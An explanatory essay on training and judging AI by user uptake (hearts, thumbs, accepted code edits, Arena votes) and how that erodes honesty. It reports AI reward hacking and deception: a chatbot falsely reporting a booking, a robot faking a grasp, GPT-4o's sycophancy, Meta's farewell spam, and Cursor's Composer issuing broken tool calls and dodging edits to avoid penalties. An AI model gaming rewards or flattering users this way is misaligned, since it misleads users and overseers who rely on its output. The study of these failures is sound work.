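# Training and judging AI by whether people accept its output, and what that does to honesty

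## What does it mean to reward an AI for being taken up?

Developers train and compare AI systems partly by how people react to their output. When a user clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, or a programmer keeps a line of code that an assistant suggested, the developer can record that reaction, turn it into a score, and train the system to score higher. This is a problem because people sometimes welcome wrong answers.

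Suppose a user has a cold and asks a chatbot to confirm that leftover antibiotics will clear it up. The chatbot agrees and compliments the user on acting early. The user is pleased and clicks thumbs-up. Antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds, but the cold goes away within a week or so anyway, so the user never finds out the answer was wrong. The developer logs the click as a success, and the next round of training makes similar answers slightly more likely.

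In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra source of reward in training. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to the combined effect of several adjustments, including the use of thumbs data.

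### Who reacts, when, and with what in view

Uptake is what people do with an output after they receive it, such as liking, accepting, keeping, acting on, reusing or citing it. An uptake signal is a record of one of these reactions. For chatbots alone, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) lists thumbs up or down, whether the user carries on with the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. These signals have little in common except that a person produced them. They differ in who reacts, when, and what that person could check.

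| Signal | Who reacts | When | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Paid rater | At once, often against a clock | Whatever fits into the minutes allowed |
| Thumbs-up or heart | User | At once | The text, against what the user already knows |
| Accepted code edit | User | At once, or after a test run | Whether the code runs on the cases at hand |
| Return the next day | User | After a day | Some of the consequences, perhaps |
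| Citation | Later researchers | Months or years on | The argument and data, if they look |

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, usually under written guidelines. Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, object that these raters may not share the priorities of everyday users. Users have a stake in the answer, which can make their ratings better or worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that people may reward responses that support their own biases, especially when they rate as users. A developer can also count approval only when it comes from people who usually disagree with one another, a rule researchers call bridging.

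The timing of feedback matters because many bad answers seem fine at first. With delayed feedback, the developer collects a person's judgement after they have seen the consequences of relying on the output. Users give most thumbs-ups before then. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in production, reports that thumbs-ups cluster on final answers and friendly goodbyes. The chatbots' developers judged models of user reactions unsuitable for direct optimisation.

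Developers are probably most likely to overlook what people can check, because it doesn't show up in the data. Williams and colleagues simulated a chatbot that tries to book a flight and gets an error from the booking tool. The user sees only the chatbot's message, so at that moment a false report of success looks exactly like a true one and earns the same approval. Waiting would expose the lie, because the user eventually turns up at the airport. But if someone takes antibiotics for a cold, even waiting won't reveal that they were useless, since the cold gets better with or without them.

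### From a reaction to a reward

A language model can answer the same prompt in a vast number of ways, some far more likely than others. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which means a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. During training, the model writes answers, the developer's software gives each one a numerical score called a reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

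Training produces more answers than a developer can pay people to score. So the developer collects a limited number of human judgements, trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and uses its predictions as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it could work with human feedback on less than 1% of a system's interactions with its environment. Evaluators watched pairs of short clips, of a simulated robot for instance, and chose the better one. An algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices, and the robot was trained to score highly on that function. The evaluators then compared new clips, chosen where the function's predictions were least certain.

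The same training method can use reactions from users instead of paid comparisons. Han and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model to predict the chance that a user would leave a heart on a response.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what the developer really wants, such as a correct program, from what people approve when their time is limited, and both of these from what the reward model scores highly. Error can enter at either gap. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes about what people approve, the result is often gibberish or padding, which people can reject once they see it. Exploiting people's own mistakes is worse, because the output then looks good to the people whose job was to catch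 the problem.

The size of these effects depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes the policy towards high-reward answers. Developers can raise it by letting training move the model further from its starting point, or by leaving the model unchanged, drawing many candidate answers to each question and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat both as forms of optimisation pressure and stress that it amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it. The bias has to come from the people whose reactions trained the reward model.

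### Correct, honest, approved

An output is correct if it meets a standard that doesn't depend on how people react to it, while approval is that reaction. For example, a proof is correct if a proof checker accepts it, and a booking is correct if the flight is actually booked. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people accept as right, best measures the gap between correctness and approval.

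An invented example shows why approval alone can mislead. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Readers accept 55 of the right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so approval is 65% and the false acceptance rate is 25%. After a round of training, the model still gets 60 right and readers still accept 55 of those, but they now accept 22 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen to 77%, so a developer who tracks only approval would ship the new version, even though the false acceptance rate has more than doubled to 55%.

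Measuring the false acceptance rate requires a trustworthy answer key and a realistic audience. Wen and colleagues, who call it the human false positive rate, took their answer key for reading questions from groups of three to five people with no time limit. They then gave other people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They computed the rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it failed could not distort the comparison.

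A model is honest when it says what its own information supports, with matching confidence and without misleading. Its answer can still be wrong if that information is wrong. A model can also be right by luck while being dishonest, for instance when it abandons the answer its information supports to please a user who happens to be right.

Whether the chatbot in the antibiotics case was dishonest depends on how the same model answers when nobody hints at the answer they hope for. If it then replies that antibiotics don't work on colds, it contradicted its own information to please the user. If it recommends antibiotics to everyone, it is wrong but not dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. For each of 1,500 factual propositions, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, they gave the model a task that created a reason to state something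 false, then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. They treated a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief. They counted a clear statement against that belief as a lie, even if it happened to be true, and measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Of 30 leading models from early 2025, none was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the test's examples. The test covers outright falsehoods but not omissions, and the pressure comes from the prompt rather than a reward, so it can't show what training on uptake does. It does show that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest, and Ren and colleagues complain that many benchmarks presented as honesty tests measure accuracy.

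The same caution applies to most research on uptake. A finding that people accept more wrong answers after training shows that the answers mislead, but not whether the model had better information and withheld it. Only some studies make the further comparison needed to find out. Work on sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, comes closer than most. Shapira and colleagues count agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, and exclude errors the model would have made without the signal.

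A model's confidence needs to be checked separately from its correctness. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI should follow, counts it as dishonest to distort confidence to win approval. It proposes to test for this by comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities as the wording of the question changes. Such a test could catch some unverifiable confidence, meaning assurance, detail or sourcing that the evidence does not support and that the audience cannot or does not check. Even a correct answer has this fault if it cites a source that doesn't exist.

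Developers who want honesty can't easily reward it, because they usually can't read a model's beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that a reward that depends only on behaviour can't directly pick out the answers the model believes, but that rewarding correctness can work instead, without access to those beliefs. The paper's example is a football referee who trusts the linesmen. If the referee earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review later finds correct, the best policy is always to follow the linesmen, because their call is what the referee believes most likely. If the bonus depends on applause from the home crowd, the best policy is to guess what the crowd wants, and the referee's own view of the play matters only so far as the crowd shares it. A fallible reviewer falls somewhere in between, and human feedback usually does too.

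### Where the worry comes from

The problem appeared in the 2017 project that made RLHF practical. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be grasping the object while holding nothing. Evaluators preferred those clips, and their preferences became the reward. No one had to build in an intention to deceive, because training rewarded any position that looked like a grasp. Without changing who judged or when, the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

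Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, stated the worry in general form in *What failure looks like* (March 2019). He contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, a distinction he credits to Wei Dai. Someone who wants to convince a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works, because the result arrives quickly and is easy to measure. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because that requires understanding what would make the advice good.

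The argument is that machine learning, as a very powerful form of trial and error, widens the existing advantage of goals that are easy to measure. For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and fix it. As systems grow more complicated, the fixes also come to depend on trial and error, judged by some other easy measure, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over what happens.

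This is a forecast, and its weakest part is probably the claim about repair. On the forum LessWrong, Carl Shulman told Christiano that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse things like Facebook's click-maximising manipulation. Christiano expected that people would most likely avoid catastrophe, and meant the essay as a picture of how things go if they don't. The Bob example may also be less clear-cut than it seems, because if Bob can report a year later whether he regrets his vote, help is partly measurable, though only as well as Bob can tell by then.

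The underlying principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits this wording to Marilyn Strathern.

### The case for uptake

Developers still have good reasons to use uptake, most obviously cost. Reactions come from ordinary use, and Williams and colleagues note that they are free to the company that runs the model. Only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, but there were enough for Han and colleagues to assemble a training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Human judgement can also take less time than writing down what one wants. The 2017 robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. Researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got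 a less elegant flip.

Uptake also comes from the people the system is supposed to serve. A guideline can't anticipate what every user needs, and a user who clicks thumbs-down has usually found a real fault, as OpenAI observed even while explaining its failed update. But *Position* reports that people rank honesty among the qualities they value most in AI, and argues that their reactions during a conversation reward the opposite. Taking users seriously therefore doesn't settle whether to train on the values they report or on their reactions.

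The argument for rewarding uptake is hardest to answer when the work has no answer key. Unit tests can score a program, but nothing comparable can score a research idea that nobody has tried. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, therefore use citations, arguing that they reflect the judgment of a whole research community and cost far less than hiring experts to annotate ideas. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) similarly proposes using the record of what each field published and in which tier of journal. Without uptake, such fields may realistically have no training signal at all. But without an answer key, nobody can compute a false acceptance rate either, at least until someone tries the ideas.

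## Who trains models on uptake today, and how?

Companies with many users have the most uptake to train on, and several have published how they use it. Meta has trained a chatbot on heart reactions, Cursor has trained a programming assistant on what people do with its edits, and the developers of the Qwen models have trained on engineers' replies to a coding assistant. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train GPT-4o. X also uses uptake to help decide which AI-written Community Notes (its crowd-rated fact-checks) readers see, and some researchers train models on citations. Companies choose what to disclose and mostly report successes, so these accounts can't show how common the practice is.

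### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts were linked to slightly higher odds that a new user would stay. When the share of a person's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The comparison controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users, because people who like chatbots more may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

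The reward model that predicts hearts, called P[Love], reads up to ten turns of conversation. To check it, the researchers ran ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores for each version. Those averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that the versions produced in live tests. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly for hearts, so the check shows that P[Love] could rank ordinary models, but not what happens when a model is trained to score well on it.

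Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in how much P[Love] counted. In all three, a helpfulness score had a weight of 0.7 and a safety score had a weight of 0.3. Both scores came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

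| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

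Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages mean less than they seem to, because the model that produces the scores was trained only to pick the better of two answers. Adding the same amount to every score would change the percentages but not which answer ranks higher. It is clearer that answers became less helpful, by the annotators' standard, as P[Love] counted for more. Han and colleagues attribute this to a limited training budget, since training used to raise P[Love] can't also be used to improve helpfulness.

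The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The model also began to close conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, and P[Love] scored farewells higher as a result. At the highest weight, the model answered gibberish with a goodbye, and did so again when the user sent more. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only at the weight of 0.3, but the share of replies with "bye" had already almost tripled at 0.1.

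The farewells scored well because of an error in the reward model, which had learned when people tend to leave hearts but not why. Better data might fix that error, but it wouldn't stop P[Love] from penalizing valid refusals, because users tend not to reward a chatbot that turns them down, even when it should. Han and colleagues tried filtering unsafe conversations out of the training data, found that it barely helped, and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the penalty.

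P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users had given some of the hearts in its training data to factual answers they seemed to think were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A reward that ignores accuracy can score a warm wrong answer above a flat correct one, though it doesn't by itself push a model towards falsehood.

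Meta was more cautious with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions whose main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict users' reactions and kept two, one for whether the user would reply within ten minutes and one for whether the user would leave a thumbs-up. It used these to help select examples for the model to imitate, but not as rewards.

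Meta still based its final judgement of each new version on users' behaviour, comparing it with the old version in a week-long live test. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, for which engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. It had beaten its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. It had also started to overuse emojis. The team changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and from then on treated a win rate above 65% as a sign that training had gone too far.

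### Edits at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, developed one of the fastest published loops for updating a model's weights from user reactions. It first used the method on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, and then on Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. The company developed the method before its sale to SpaceX, which it announced in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

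*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its model Composer. Cursor gives users a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from their sessions, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It adjusts the weights, runs the new version on coding tests to catch regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because users' reactions are most useful for training the version they reacted to, and training on reactions to an older version makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

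Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. This method avoids the problem by using real users. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error for these figures. Both figures also measure uptake, so they show that users were more content with the code, but not necessarily that it was better.

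Composer learned two ways to avoid being marked down. One was to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Tool calls are the structured commands it uses to act on a user's files, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a kept edit earns one point, a rejected edit loses one, and Composer has a one-in-five chance of getting a task right. An honest attempt then loses 0.6 points on average, while a broken tool call loses nothing. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls can take their place. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

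Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. With the same invented numbers, asking scores higher than editing whenever the edit's chance of success is below one half. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had left the reward alone. Asking is often right, and a model that asks when it is unsure is more honest than one that guesses, but this reward favoured questions even when the request was clear. Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how.

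### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live reactions gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Live tests can expose problems that a reward model misses. The reward model for user conversations rated version 12 of Meta's characters highly, but the live test exposed a problem within a week. Simulations also have weaknesses that real users don't share. When the Qwen developers trained a model to pass software tests, it learned to look up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. That ruins a test of programming skill, but a user with a broken program might be delighted to get the fix.

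But the argument works only for faults that users notice. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor found even the needless questions through its own monitoring, although every affected user could see them. If Composer writes a function that calculates subscription renewals and goes wrong only on 29 February, a user who tries it on a few dates in June will see the right results and keep it. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so training rewards the function long before the bug appears. Nobody reports the bug, and if code like this is quicker to write or easier to read than code that handles leap years, training will favour it.

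Cursor's tests before each release offer some protection because they don't depend on what users notice, but they can only catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults that show up when the program runs, but it may make hidden faults worse, since a user who comes back to several hours of work will probably read a smaller share of it.

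### Engineers' replies at Qwen

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models turned users' ordinary replies, such as "revert it", into training data. They collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at their own company and a coding assistant. A language model then labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous turn.

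The labelling rules show how hard it is to infer acceptance. "Looks good" is positive, and so is building on the assistant's work, as when a user asks for a new field "based on this data structure". Moving on to an unrelated task is neutral, even if the message starts with "okay", because nothing shows that the user checked the last result. An error message is negative if it came from running the assistant's code, but neutral if the assistant had asked to see it. "Did you forget to add the index?" is negative, since the user evidently knows the answer. A message that mixes praise and complaint is negative, and when the meaning is unclear the label should lean towards neutral.

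Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied people mostly ask for the next thing.

To train on these labels, the Qwen team divided each conversation into stretches of assistant output that drew the same kind of reaction. For each positive or negative stretch, they calculated the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy. Training raised this ratio for stretches that users approved and lowered it for stretches they rejected. On neutral stretches, the model learned to imitate the text. The baseline model ignored the labels and imitated all the conversations equally.

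On an internal software engineering benchmark, the baseline solved 14.8% of tasks and the model trained on the labels solved 28.1%. Training on people's reactions also made the model correct more often on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bugs in which software tests are used to check whether a fix works. The score there rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. This is better evidence for training on uptake than Meta's hearts or Cursor's surviving edits, because the test results don't depend on whether anybody liked the code.

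Much of the useful information seems to have come from complaints, which were almost six times as common as approval. When the team reduced the weight on rejected stretches in the preference training, performance fell. This makes sense because complaints, like thumbs-downs, usually point to a real fault, while users may approve output without checking it. An engineer's "it throws an error" is close to a test result. Senior engineers are also better than most users at spotting bad code, so the gain may not carry over to a chatbot that gives the public medical or legal advice.

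The team had a language model score how the two models behaved on bugs they failed to fix. The model trained on reactions did 13.9% better in a category that includes both claiming success without checking and technical slips such as wrong commands, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement was in honesty.

The Qwen team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" because they are the ones who know what they wanted. The team decided against training a reward model on users' reactions, arguing that a stronger model would learn to exploit the gap between the reward model and what users really want. Labelling past conversations avoids some of that danger, because the labels are fixed before the model trains on them.

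Users may know what they wanted without being able to tell whether they got it. The labelling instructions include an example in which the assistant writes a function that calls itself and never stops, and the user glances at its first line and says it looks fine. The instructions classify this as a dangerous sample and forbid using it as a positive example. The labelling model judged 98.9% of users' evaluations to be reasonable, but the team had stripped long tool outputs from the conversations it read. It could catch an obvious bug in the text, though both it and the user would often miss a bug that appears only when the code runs.

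### Corrections at Tencent

Users who correct a model's output reveal more than users who reject it, because the correction shows what they wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from such corrections in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant used at Tencent. When the assistant suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system records the code that is now between them. A language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and another check removes samples with syntax errors or passwords. The assistant then learns to produce the user's final code from the original context.

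This method uses no reward. It also removes some of the incentive to please, because the assistant learns from what the user left in the file, whether or not that resembles its suggestion. But a suggestion that the user accepts unread and never revisits still goes into the training data as the right answer.

Over five months of refinements to the system, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. Cursor's experience makes it hard to believe Dong and colleagues' claim that acceptance is an "un-gamifiable" measure. An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when it is unsure, and Echo's training data includes examples in which the correct output is no suggestion. Withholding suggestions probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the assistant's share of all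 the code developers wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Neither number measures whether the code was right. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code a developer leaves behind may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick hack.

### Uptake without a reward

A company can select for uptake without including it in the reward, by testing several versions of a model and keeping the one users respond to best. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an AI search feature on the Chinese social platform RedNote, trained with a reward that combined several measures of answer quality. The developers then compared it with the previous version on live users, found improvements on all their main engagement metrics, and reported that the rate of bad answers stayed very low. Cognition, which makes coding agents, writes that feedback from production drives changes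 to its training runs, but doesn't describe that feedback as the reward.

Selecting versions this way is weaker than reinforcement learning, since a company might compare a few dozen versions in a year while training compares millions of answers. It is also harder for outsiders to detect, because it won't appear in a description of the training reward. The metrics also need interpretation. RedNote's developers took the changes in user behaviour as a sign that people were getting what they needed from one answer and had less need to rephrase their searches, but a wrong answer can have the same effect if it convinces the user to stop looking.

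## How well does uptake measure correctness?

Uptake can be used to compare AI systems even if nobody trains on it. The earlier example of 100 questions showed that uptake can rise while accuracy stays the same. Comparing two models shows how this harms people who act on the answers. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 700 right. Readers then decide which answers to accept.

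| | A: accepted | A: rejected | B: accepted | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 630 | 70 | 665 | 35 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 180 | 195 | 105 |

B scores higher than A on uptake, 86% to 75%, but readers also accept more of its wrong answers, 65% compared with 40%. If someone acts on every answer they accept, 16% of the answers they act on will be wrong with A and 23% with B.

Uptake mixes three quantities: the share of answers that are right (c), the share of right answers that people accept (h), and the false acceptance rate (f):

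uptake = c × h + (1 − c) × f

Of B's 11-point lead, 3.5 points come from readers accepting more right answers and 7.5 from readers accepting more wrong ones. This split can't be seen from total uptake, and a more accurate model can even score lower. If model C gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and readers accept 90% of those and 20% of the wrong ones, its uptake is only 76%.

*Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more useful measure called verifiability, which is how often people correctly judge whether an output is right. Readers judge 81% of A's answers correctly, 77% of B's and 88% of C's, so they are least accurate on B, the model with the highest uptake.

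### Do explanations help people spot wrong advice?

People might catch more mistakes if they could see the reasons behind an answer. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and gave its confidence. It was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

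Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's top choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Earlier studies found that explanations helped, but the AI there was better at the task than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores.

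Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and answers from a fictitious assistant. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
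|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each answer was justified, from one to seven. Answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.5 whether they were right or wrong, so those ratings were almost no help in judging accuracy.

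Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when the links were real and mostly accurate, as they were here. Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. They agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications, with explanations. People followed 68% of the right advice with the plainest display and 77% with the fullest, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 44% to 35%.

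People's decisions became about five percentage points more accurate because the AI was usually right, but people got no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same shift would have made their decisions less accurate.

People were especially persuaded when they saw the two assessments agree. In those cases, showing the assessments cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. Yet the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake.

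### What programmers accept

Whether developers accept code also depends on things other than the code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 interactions between developers at a large technology company and a coding assistant. They trained a small neural network to predict, before a suggestion appeared on the screen, whether the developer would accept it. The network was correct 92% of the time on a test set balanced between accepted and rejected suggestions.

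The most important predictors of acceptance included the version of the developer's editing software and how often they had accepted suggestions before. Accepted suggestions also tended to come after longer gaps and with less code above them. None of these features measures whether the code works, although the software version partly reflects which AI model the assistant was using. A team that accepts suggestions readily could therefore report higher uptake than a more sceptical team with the same assistant. Accepting takes one keystroke, and a developer may accept code while planning to fix it afterwards.

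Agents' work is harder to judge because there is more of it to read. Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches (sets of changes to existing code) were consistently longer than human-written patches for the same problems. They cite a survey by the software company Sonar in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the greatest difficulty reviewing agents' work.

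Wang and colleagues also say that experienced developers prefer to check an agent's work by inspecting the code, while novices may rely on plain-language explanations and on what they can see the program do. Given how explanations affected people in the other experiments, this evidence may expose mistakes poorly. Tests written by the agent don't solve the problem, because an agent that misunderstood the request can repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. Novices may therefore give the least informative feedback, even though they gain the most from an agent.

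### When tests pass code that people reject

Automated tests can be wrong too, and people sometimes catch errors that the tests miss. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the same set the Qwen team used to test its coding model. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes go into their projects, didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

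Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automated testing.

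Maintainers rejected some patches for their style or for not following the project's conventions, and those patches may still be correct in the narrow sense. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug, problems the tests had missed. Human developers can usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

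These results make the Qwen team's gain on SWE-bench Verified harder to interpret. Maintainers might reject some of the additional patches that passed, although training on engineers' replies could have taught the model what maintainers look for.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked. The 68% figure also casts doubt on uptake as a measure of correctness, because experts rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. One person's verdict is therefore weak evidence, even when that person knows the code well.

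### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards turn many such verdicts into a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a rating. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win about 91% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They had an AI judge score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how much voters cared about accuracy, length, formatting and other features. Accuracy had the largest effect. All else equal, a typical voter picks an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time.

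But a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, a smaller advantage than an answer gets from being one standard deviation longer (60%). The analysis also implies that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, though errors by the AI judge may explain part of this. Voters are therefore much better at rejecting bad answers than at choosing between good ones, and about two-thirds of the answers scored 8 or higher.

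A leaderboard can reward length and still roughly track ability. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, yet the ratings of ten models correlated at 0.73 with their progress on benchmarks.

Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a correction for style in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They treated features such as length as if they were extra competitors with ratings of their own:

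log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (effect of length × difference in length) + similar terms for headers, bold text and lists

Fitting all these terms to the votes together gives an estimate of each model's strength with style held constant, and this changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that added emoji and tone. In that version, the coefficient for length was about eight times that for headers, and a positive tone also helped win votes.

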